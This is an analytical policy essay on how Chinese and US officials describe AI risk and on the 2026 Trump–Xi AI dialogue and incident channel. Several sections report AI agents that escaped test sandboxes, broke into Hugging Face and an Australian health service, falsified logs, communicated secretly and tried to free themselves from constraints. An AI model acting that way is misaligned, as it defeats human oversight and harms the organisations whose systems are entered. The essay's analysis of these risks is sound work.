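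The Los Angeles Times may have meant only that AI's capabilities were growing very fast, in which case its wording was loose rather than wrong. But the same report discusses agents that went rogue at American companies, so most readers would have thought Chen feared the same thing. The newspaper also quoted an unnamed American official who thought the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. The official may know from other sources of private Chinese worries about runaway AI, but Chen's six dangers don't include it. An American negotiator who relied on the "runaway" reading would arrive in Beijing expecting to discuss systems that nobody can stop, and might find Chinese officials more interested in faked videos and chip controls.

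Chen's omission should count only modestly against the idea that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. Some of it reflects his job, since his ministry deals with hostile people. Suppose a security minister who had this fear would leave it off such a list with a probability of 0.6, and one who did not would leave it off with a probability of 0.9. An observer who started at even odds that Chen had the fear should then lower that estimate to 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but any reasonable choice should give a modest drop.

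Political caution does not explain why Chen left out loss of control. Xi had spoken publicly about it two months earlier, and the regulator that publishes the magazine had just listed it as a danger.

### The regulators' lists

China's official list of AI risks included loss of control before Xi mentioned it in public. In September 2024 a national standards committee that works under the internet regulator published its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a non-binding guide for companies and agencies. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. The last risk listed, under ethics, is that AI might become uncontrollable "in the future". The committee imagined systems that acquire resources and copy themselves, become self-aware, and try to take control from humans.

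That describes runaway AI more explicitly than any Chinese leader has, but it comes at the end of a long list and is in the future tense, which suggests that the drafters considered it a remote possibility and included it for completeness. In September 2025, version 2.0 gave the subject more prominence by adding the prevention of loss of control to the guiding principles. It also added a class of risks that derive from AI's use. Xi used the same vocabulary in Shanghai when he paired "inherent" and "derivative" risks, which suggests that his speechwriters were drawing on the regulators' work.

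By September 2026 the regulator was treating the danger as a present one. Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, presented five risks at a press conference, according to Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), whose title announces five kinds of AI security risk:

1. Built-in weaknesses, such as reasoning that nobody can inspect and results that change with a tiny disturbance in the input.
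2. Leaps in capability, under which an "extreme loss-of-control risk" is beginning to show.
3. AI agents, which carry out tasks where earlier systems only answered questions.
4. Misuse, from illegal content to biological research that breaks ethical limits, along with lost jobs.
5. "Technological hegemony" on the part of certain countries.

Under the second heading, Wang said several technology giants had recently disclosed incidents in which large models went out of control. During safety evaluations, agents had bypassed their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attacked real systems without authorisation. She evidently meant American companies such as OpenAI. She called for "high vigilance".

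Xi's use of *shikong* (loss of control) in Shanghai was ambiguous. Wang used the same word but said what had got out of control, how, and what it had attacked. She gave the clearest answer of any Chinese official discussed so far to the first of the four questions for judging an official's words, which is whether the speaker means AI acting on its own. But she is a deputy bureau chief, and officials at that level explain policy more than they make it.

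Loss of control is second on Wang's list, but the order seems to be a way of arranging the subject rather than a ranking of the regulator's priorities. The items run from flaws inside the technology outwards to products, users and foreign governments. Loss of control also shares its heading with a more familiar worry, that AI finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. Even the item on agents, which mentions AI acting autonomously, ends with examples of human attackers hijacking agents to break into networks or steal secrets.

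The change from "in the future" in 2024 to a risk that is beginning to show in 2026 probably owes more to the American incidents than to theory, which fits Chan's remark that China has been watching them closely. It also means the regulator's evidence for runaway AI comes from other countries' laboratories. The Los Angeles Times notes that Chinese diplomats have been able to argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances. An official who reasons this way may see loss of control as a problem for the Americans to fix. Wang did not say that an American system might harm China or that a Chinese one might escape.

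### What the regulators police

The regulator puts effort into campaigns such as its 2026 special operation against the abuse of AI applications. By early September, it had removed more than 5.61 million items, dealt with more than 49,000 accounts and acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Guangming Online's report on the operation's second phase, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

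The published examples cover seven kinds of offence. Users had rewritten classic novels into "digital swill", invented disaster scenes, put celebrities' faces on vulgar dances, posted violent or disturbing images, made harmful cartoons for children, and run fake accounts with software that imitates real people. Some apps also offered AI characters with pornographic profiles. The companies behind chatbots such as Doubao and Qianwen had to check their training text and restrict what the systems could say. These offences and restrictions all concern content that people make with AI or that AI shows them, and they fall under political control in the broad sense, which includes the Party's idea of public morals.

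Clean-up campaigns deal with what is already online, so the absence of runaway agents from this one is weak evidence of what officials fear, though better evidence of what they are equipped to do. Companies have built face databases and filters for forbidden images, and local offices have experience correcting apps one by one, but little of this would help an engineer whose agent had broken out of a test.

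The Los Angeles Times reports that China already has a process governing the release of advanced AI systems. A regulator could add a test for attempts to escape. But the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A check before release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident, so officials would also need to inspect companies' internal work.

### "Fearmongering" and technological hegemony

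The day after Chen's article appeared, a foreign ministry spokesperson complained about American talk of danger. According to the Los Angeles Times, the spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which would disrupt global AI governance and serve "no one's interests". On its face, this looks like a denial that AI is dangerous.

The New York Times reports that Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesperson, was responding to a question about whether China's AI industry threatened the United States. He said that "threat narratives" and malicious competition would make it harder for countries to regulate AI together. The two newspapers were probably translating the same remark, since both versions combine threats, competition and damage to governance. If so, the ministry was rejecting the idea that China is dangerous and said nothing about whether AI systems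 might escape human control. The New York Times interpreted the remark more broadly, as an accusation that American companies were exaggerating the technology's dangers.

Americans had made warnings about AI hard to separate from efforts to stay ahead of China. Over the same weekend Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an open letter about the dangers of AI outrunning its safeguards. He also argued that democracies must keep their lead over China, and supported restricting chip sales to slow Chinese progress. A Chinese official who accepted his warning about AI would seem to be conceding his argument about China too. In an editorial that weekend, the Global Times dismissed Amodei's hope of containing China as a fantasy.

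The official lists also reflect the belief that American safety talk serves American dominance. Chen's fourth danger is that countries with a lead in AI restrict others "in the name of" national security. Wang's fifth includes export controls and the spread of foreign values through training data. She also accused certain countries of fabricating test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology.

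That charge matters for cooperation, because outsiders rely on tests to learn whether a model is safe. If Chinese regulators think foreign results are propaganda, an American warning that a Chinese model tried to evade its controls will not persuade them. Results might persuade them if both countries had designed the tests and each could run them on its own computers. The two countries would therefore have to work together on testing methods before making any agreement that relied on results.

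The suspicion has some basis, since American advocates of staying ahead do use safety as an argument, and several of them would profit from a lasting lead. But people can suspect the motive behind a warning without rejecting its content. Wang evidently saw no contradiction in putting hegemony and runaway models on the same list.

### Whether fear would lead to negotiation

Daniel Remler objects that the Party could dislike an uncontrollable AI without wanting to negotiate over it, especially while it thinks China is behind. Chen's article gives this some support that does not depend on guessing at Chinese leaders' private views. The minister's proposals for dealing with AI's dangers start with Party leadership at home and end with international cooperation.

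Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, went further, telling The New York Times that Beijing was approaching talks with the United States "through a lens of rivalry" and would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. This is a persuasive account of Chen's priorities, but it is weaker evidence of what Beijing would sign, because some agreements don't require giving up either one.

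Chan reads the situation differently. He understood Chen's article as a broad warning that AI creates new vulnerabilities and that China must respond faster, partly with AI of its own. His evidence that Beijing worries about loss of control comes from other speeches and documents. He also told the Los Angeles Times that China seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind.

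Remler and Chan disagree about whether being behind in AI makes Beijing more or less willing to make a deal. Remler argues that a country that is behind has little to offer, and that a limit on the most capable systems could keep it behind for years. According to Chan, such a country gains most when the leader slows down, and it is also exposed to accidents in laboratories it cannot inspect. Both effects are probably real, and they favour different kinds of agreement. China would have reason to welcome limits on American companies and to resist any that stopped it from catching up.

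Chen's first remedy may be the hardest to carry out, because foreign inspectors might need to see a laboratory's training data, computers and internal records to verify that it was not running a dangerous system. The principle that the Party manages data is a direct obstacle to such access, whatever Chen thinks about runaway AI, and the ministry that would have to approve the inspectors also hunts for foreign spies. A promise to report serious incidents requires much less of each government, since each decides for itself what to tell the other.

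## How US leaders describe the threat

American leaders describe AI's dangers in two ways, often both in the same speech, which helps explain why Chinese officials distrust their warnings.

US leaders describe the threat from AI in two ways. The first is as a contest that the US could lose to a rival with better AI, and the remedies are to build faster, guard secrets and keep the best chips out of the rival's hands. The second is as a hazard from systems that their operators cannot stop, and the remedies are testing, delay and limits. The first description usually goes with threats from rivals and the second with threats that countries share, though misuse by terrorists fits neither well.

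A US leader can take the risk of losing control of AI seriously without supporting talks with Beijing. In January 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill to cut US ties with China in AI research and trade. That September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced another that would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, partly to assess how likely a loss of control is.

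### The Biden administration

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that brought loss of control into American regulation, though only as part of a definition. The order required companies to report their most powerful models to the government and gave three examples of what made such a model dangerous. It might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, it might carry out powerful cyberattacks, or it might evade human control through deception, which is clearly a case of AI acting on its own.

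Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London during the Bletchley summit. She said AI could endanger the existence of humanity, but her examples were of people using AI to launch cyberattacks and make biological weapons. She then asked her audience to give equal attention to harms already happening, such as an old man losing his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

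Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other dangerous models. The memorandum's first objective, however, was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

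Sullivan gave loss of control less attention in public. In an interview with the news outlet Axios shortly before he left office, he warned of lethal weapons in many more hands, job losses and widespread misinformation, and stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

In his farewell address of January 2025, Biden asked for safeguards that would make AI safe for all humankind, then said that "America—not China—must lead the world in the development of AI". The same week, his administration issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips to most of the world. His officials' documents described loss of control more explicitly than their successors' have. But his officials never suggested that an American lead might fail to protect Americans, and they spent much more effort on chips than on talks with Beijing.

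### Vance, the Action Plan and the United Nations

Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He was less certain three months later, when Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked him on a podcast whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans would end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China did not.

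Vance did not dismiss the danger, and he told Douthat that he had read a well-known scenario in which AI systems escape their makers. He objected to a pause because China might not join it, which is the trust dilemma from the worked game. He did not propose asking Beijing whether it would join, though that would have been the natural next step. His answer is good evidence of what he believed, because it was unscripted and made the government look less capable than a vice-president would like.

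The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, mostly presents AI as a contest. It opens by describing a race for global dominance, which it compares to the space race. It also acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding and controlling AI systems. The main reason is that armed forces find it hard to use a system whose behaviour they can't predict. The plan treats this unpredictability as an obstacle to winning and proposes no talks with China about it.

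At the United Nations in September 2025, Trump described a common biological threat. He condemned reckless research on man-made pathogens and offered to lead an effort to enforce the treaty that bans biological weapons, using an AI verification system that every country could trust. He said in passing that AI could be dangerous, but in his proposal people create the danger and AI is used to check compliance. His silence on runaway AI is a little more telling because he was willing to describe another danger as one that crosses borders and needs an international response.

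### Trump in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower development, and Trump responded almost entirely in terms of the contest with China. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that at a golf tournament in Ireland he complained about "negative forces" predicting things he said would not happen, although he did not rule out some guardrails. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, he said all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". He wrote on social media of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", the Los Angeles Times reported.

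Trump was most explicit about loss of control in a phone call to Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes Trump as telling him, "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world." Trump also called the whole idea a hoax. He was plainly talking about AI acting on its own, while Chinese leaders' remarks on loss of control leave it unclear whether they mean that.

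Trump's denial is still weak evidence of what he believes, just as a warning might be. He wanted companies to keep building data centres despite growing opposition, so he had a reason to call the danger a hoax whether or not he thought it was one. State lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026).

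Two months later, after his party had lost badly in the midterm elections, Trump changed his tone in an interview with Douthat for *60 Minutes*, which CBS broadcast on 8 November. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) lists AI after the election losses, the Iran war and allegations of corruption. Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) interpreted this as openness to guardrails. It was a retreat from his earlier use of "hoax", since saying that the risks can be managed acknowledges that they exist.

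Douthat also reminded Trump that some AI executives put the chance of the technology destroying humanity at 10 per cent. According to Lautier's French account of the interview, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump replied that the risk was less real than people said and that the Justice Department could manage it. Trump added that he had told the head of a leading AI company to get ready for prison.

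Trump's threat to prosecute suggests he thinks the people running AI companies, rather than the AI itself, might get out of control. Fear of prosecution may lead executives to run their laboratories more carefully, which would make a loss of control less likely. But this only works while somebody is in charge of the system. The Justice Department cannot deter an AI that has stopped obeying the company, and neither can "a smart president."

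Trump gave China as his reason for pressing on. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said. This argument makes the size of the danger irrelevant, which may explain why a 10 per cent chance of extinction did not seem to trouble him. Take the payoffs of the earlier game, where the winner gets 10, the loser gets 0 and a catastrophe costs each country 20. Suppose that somebody will build the AI whatever Trump decides, and that it causes a catastrophe with the same probability *p* whoever builds it. The two choices are then worth

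build it: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*

leave it to China: −20*p*

The payoff from building it is 10(1 − *p*) higher than from holding back, so building is better unless catastrophe is certain. At a risk of 10 per cent, the payoffs are 7 for building and −2 for holding back. At 50 per cent they are −5 and −10, so a leader who reasons this way would still build. Convincing him that the danger is larger would not change his choice. He would hold back only if he came to believe that China might too, or that an American race adds to the danger.

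Trump also claimed that China "has no guardrails". Douthat objected that it has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. If Trump were right, that would be a reason for talks, because a rival without safeguards might lose control of a system that then reached American networks. Trump concluded only that the United States must not fall behind.

### The alarmed officials

Some of Trump's officials seem to take the risks of AI more seriously than he does. According to the Los Angeles Times, frontier models had "spooked" parts of the administration, which had resisted regulation but reversed course over the summer of 2026 and backed a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems. Because this was a concession, it is better evidence of fear than speeches are.

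But it doesn't show that the officials feared losing control. In May, before the reversal, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos model had brought a sudden jump in power and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. As a precaution against hackers, the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to find and repair weaknesses in their software, and was starting to do the same with smaller banks. The runaway OpenAI agents of July gave officials a second reason to worry, though the spring profile of Bessent that mentioned "runaway systems" suggests that some of them had already thought of that danger.

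The alarmed officials disagreed over how to deal with China. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the president's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with Beijing at all. The White House was considering a meeting with AI executives around Xi's visit, without inviting the Chinese. Officials would plan that kind of meeting if they saw runaway AI as an American safety problem. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought that a summit with few or no guardrails would probably suit Trump and Xi "just fine".

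### Bessent's speech of 10 November 2026

Bessent has done much of the administration's talking to China, and he has named several different dangers.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Danger he named |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Television interview from Beijing | Groups other than states getting hold of powerful models |
| June | Public remarks | China getting ahead, the "biggest risk" |
| September | Event hosted by Breitbart, a right-wing news site | China pulling away, after which "nothing else would matter" |
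| 10 November | Dinner in New York | "Shared risks", misunderstanding and serious incidents |

Seth (2026) reported the June remark in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, treated the September remark as part of a shift to harsher American language before Xi's visit.

Bessent's speech of 10 November is probably the strongest public statement of shared risk by a member of Trump's cabinet. He gave it at the annual dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. The committee's page on the event (NCUSCR, 2026) describes his subject as the economic relationship, and he also talked about tariffs and farm purchases. On AI, he said a new dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding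 between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his hope that the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

It isn't clear that he meant AI acting on its own, because a general who lets software choose his targets would also displace human judgment. Ten days later Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in military decisions, which fits this second reading better. Testing before release is also ambiguous, because testers look both for help a model could give hackers and for signs that it evades control. The "misunderstanding" he wanted to prevent was between two governments.

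Bessent's speech was unusual in saying that the danger reaches both countries, but he did not explain which risks were shared or how a failure in one country would hurt the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists out-of-control agents among the risks of common concern, alongside biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but that is the reporter's list. Bessent's own example, in May, had been non-state groups obtaining the models, which both governments could try to prevent while racing each other.

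He did not come close to denying that winning protects the winner. He spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" and told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. In September he had said that nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead. By that reasoning, a runaway system could hardly be the worse outcome. His view of shared harm is closer to that of the second hypothetical minister described earlier, though he is closer to the first on the race.

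He offered a small concession, which was to share testing methods and news about accidents. In November this was still only a plan. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* noted that he made no commitment to limit the pace of AI.

Bessent was reading prepared remarks on behalf of the country in the lead, which has less reason than China to exaggerate a shared danger, so his words may deserve some weight. But he also had reasons to stress cooperation, since his audience likes it and he was speaking eight days before the opening of the conference where he would help Trump negotiate with Xi. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said at the same dinner that cooperation might not resolve every challenge but that none could be resolved without it, a conventional remark for an ambassador or visiting minister at such a dinner.

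In May, Bessent told CNBC that the United States could have full discussions with China "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted they would be having the same talks if China were as far ahead. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the discussions. But a government that saw loss of control as a common threat would have at least as much reason to talk when the race was close, because both sides are most tempted to cut corners then. If the talks depend on a comfortable American lead, they could end when the race tightens, which is when they would be most useful.

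Bessent said that the United States would put American best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Chen Yixin's article complained about countries that use security as a cover for keeping others down. A Chinese official who already believed this would take Bessent's statement as confirmation, even if Bessent meant only that someone has to write the first draft of the rules.

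### Congress

Views vary more widely in Congress than in the cabinet. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology, has said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American killer robots. The remark may be partly a joke, but it shows how leaders can treat a danger from AI itself as part of the competition between countries. An American might well prefer robots that obey Americans, but a robot that obeyed nobody would be no safer for being American. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has also cited the danger of losing the AI race.

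The clearest description of a common threat came in June 2025, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party titled *Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the witnesses whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. This was a question rather than a stated position, and a single member has little power over foreign policy, but few American politicians have said anything as close to the second minister's statement. At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, before knowing that it was safe.

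Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has gone further with his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. ControlAI, a non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, advised him on it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Seeking a ban at home implies that he does not expect the United States to be saved by building the technology first, so the bill addresses that question better than anything from the White House. But a ban that bound only American companies would face Vance's objection about China. Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's American operation, wants a verifiable international agreement under which the United States and China monitor each other.

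These remarks and bills show that members of both parties have raised the idea of losing control of AI, but a handful of them can't show what most of the 535 members of Congress think. A senator risks little by proposing a bill, especially one unlikely to pass, and members who aren't worried about runaway AI don't introduce bills to say so.

### What the public record cannot show

Trump called the danger a hoax in September and a manageable risk in November. He may have changed his mind, learned something in a briefing, or decided after the elections that he needed Democratic votes. His public statements fit all three explanations. Vance's answer to Douthat in May 2025 is more informative because it was awkward, but he gave it before any AI agent had broken into servers on its own.

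Reports of private alarm may also reflect the motives of their sources. An official who tells a newspaper that colleagues are frightened may want to push the president towards a deal, while one who says talks are pointless may want to prevent one. Former officials can speak more freely, as Sullivan has, but they are also defending what they did in office.

Leaders' private fears can differ greatly from their public language. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" while building up American nuclear forces. That October he watched a television film about a nuclear war in Kansas and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". The diary was not published until 2007. In 1983, his speeches and defence budget would have suggested that he saw nuclear weapons purely as a means of competing with the Soviet Union. Four years later he signed a treaty with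 Moscow that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

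## What the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 show

By the time Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, AI agents from an American company had broken into other organisations' computers in the United States and Australia, so officials on both sides could discuss runaway AI as something that had already happened. The two presidents agreed to set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents, and in November Trump announced that he and Xi would have "joint guardrails" for AI. These agreements suggest that both governments see some kinds of loss of control as a common threat. But they are best suited to the danger that one government will mistake a runaway agent for an attack, which a leader can worry about without believing that AI could permanently escape human control.

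### Agents in other people's computers

The Hugging Face break-in of July did limited damage, but the way it happened should worry a government. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to the Los Angeles Times, an independent investigation concluded that they had also found a way to communicate secretly. An investigator who found stolen credentials, coordinated intruders and falsified logs would normally suspect a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI could not have corrected that suspicion at first, because it did not yet know that its agents had escaped.

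The Australian case was smaller but involved a foreign government. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally, so its officials had little reason to suspect Washington of spying on its health statistics.

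In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more cases, in which agents had hidden what they had done, faked data or written instructions meant to free themselves from constraints. These disclosures made it hard for officials preparing for the summit to treat the Hugging Face incident as an isolated accident.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. That concern is some evidence that Beijing thinks an American AI failure could affect China. But China would also like its rival to slow down, which gives it another reason to raise the concern.

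### Mistaking an accident for an attack

Misattribution, in this context, means that one government takes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Tsinghua CISS warns that, given the deep mistrust between major powers, they could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. It might happen like this:

1. An agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company.
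2. The company's engineers find stolen passwords, deleted logs and traffic from American servers, which is also what they might find after an attack by American intelligence.
3. The laboratory has not noticed the escape, so Washington cannot warn Beijing. When Beijing complains, American officials deny responsibility because they know nothing about it.
4. Beijing has to choose a response before it knows who was to blame.
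5. If it retaliates with a cyberattack, Washington sees an attack that it did nothing to provoke, and has to make the same choice.

An agent about as capable as those of July would be enough for all of these steps, even if it could not take over the world, and the two countries' roles could be reversed. The country whose company is broken into suffers first, and the country that built the agent then faces retaliation for something it did not order. A lead in AI does not protect against this. The country testing the most capable agents probably has the most chances to let one escape, and may therefore face more false accusations.

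An example with invented figures shows why early warning matters. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Holding back would do China 10 units of harm if the intrusion was deliberate, and retaliating would do it 30 if the intrusion was an accident. Retaliation is then the better choice whenever the chance of a deliberate attack is above 75 per cent, so the officials retaliate.

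Now suppose Washington had warned Beijing before the Chinese found the intruder. A government that had really lost control of an agent might send such a warning with a probability of 0.6. An attacker would rarely reveal its own operation, so its probability might be 0.1. The odds of a deliberate attack then fall from 4:1 to about 2:3, a probability of 40 per cent, and China holds back. A denial issued after Beijing has complained changes the odds much less. An innocent government would issue one with a probability of 0.95 and a guilty one with a probability of 0.9, so the probability of a deliberate attack drops only from 80 to about 79 per cent, and China still retaliates.

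The example probably overstates the risk of retaliation for an ordinary intrusion. American and Chinese intelligence services have hacked each other's countries for years without starting a war, so an agent in a health portal would most likely lead to a diplomatic protest. The danger is greater if the agent reaches a power grid or a military network, or if it turns up during a crisis over Taiwan.

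Conversely, a government that had attacked its rival could blame a runaway agent, and that excuse would become more believable as real escapes became more common. A warning is therefore useful only if it includes something the other side can check.

### Talks that Beijing and Washington planned in May

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which would be the first since the Geneva talks of 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without one. The agreement came before the Hugging Face break-in, so fear of runaway agents like OpenAI's cannot explain it. The danger that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named in Beijing that week was that non-state groups might obtain powerful models.

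The talks were slow to begin. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Reuters reported that the governments were planning an AI dialogue. A later Reuters report, carried by GDN Online as *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, gave mid-September as the date and Bessent as the leader of the American side. It would have been the first official US-China meeting of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. But a White House official told Reuters that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". The consultant Paul Triolo expected little more than an attempt to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

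Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and analysts thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Many Americans suspect that Beijing talks about restraint because it is behind. Each side apparently saw the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness in the AI race.

A week before the summit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a dialogue meeting beforehand was "entirely unlikely". No separate meeting appears in the public record, but the two sides did discuss AI on 20 September in New York, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a Chinese team in economic and trade talks with Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI only one sentence in its text. *U.S. and China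 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel during these meetings. The planned AI dialogue had become one item in a trade negotiation, but the talks did produce the agreement on the channel.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both presidents had rejected recent calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development.

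Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed about AI:

| Subject | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| What the talks cover | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
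| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

Apart from the name of the technology, the two governments' accounts are nearly identical, which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording. This is a step forward from Lima in 2024, when the main Chinese readout left out the risks of AI systems. Neither government said what would count as an incident.

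The disagreement over the name began that week, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence". After the state dinner he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. According to the White House fact sheet, the two sides agreed to use it. But China's foreign ministry kept "AI" in its own text, and Xi was still saying "AI" in Chinese accounts of the November meeting. The simplest explanation is that Xi was being polite about his host's preferred term and his officials saw no reason to adopt it.

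The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not evidence that the two governments intend to discuss AI that humans cannot control. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems that already exist. Researchers reserve the term for AI far more capable than humans, the case in which loss of control most plainly threatens both countries.

The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI agent gets into a military network, those communications may matter as much as the incident channel, because generals would be the first to see the intrusion.

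### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted by Global Times (2026). He had said similar things to governments in general in Shanghai in July, but this time he was asking the United States to work with China, which comes closer to describing a shared threat. He did not use the term "loss of control", and the published account gives no example of a risk.

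Trump used the summit to reject global rules on AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. But Trump also told the summit that "we have to watch it" and called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA.

Trump said more about his conversation with Xi. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech report, quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safety measures were a good thing. When a reporter asked what minimal measures would be, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. Russian President Vladimir Putin, who joined them for a three-way meeting, said all three broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security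 threats. Because his remark was about uses of AI, it fits misuse better than loss of control.

The next day, at the White House, Trump called the minimal measures "joint guardrails". He repeated that Xi liked the term "super intelligence" and added, "Problem is, it may be too super." This was probably the closest he has come in public to treating the power of the technology itself as the danger, two months after he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. At home, growing technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. Voters from both parties had also shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth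 in data centres, although he told reporters that he would keep pushing to build them.

Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), citing CBS News, reported that Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. He also said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Cui Fan, a trade professor at a university in Beijing, thought that Washington wanted the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. American officials would probably agree, since Bessent described the understanding on military AI in nearly the same way.

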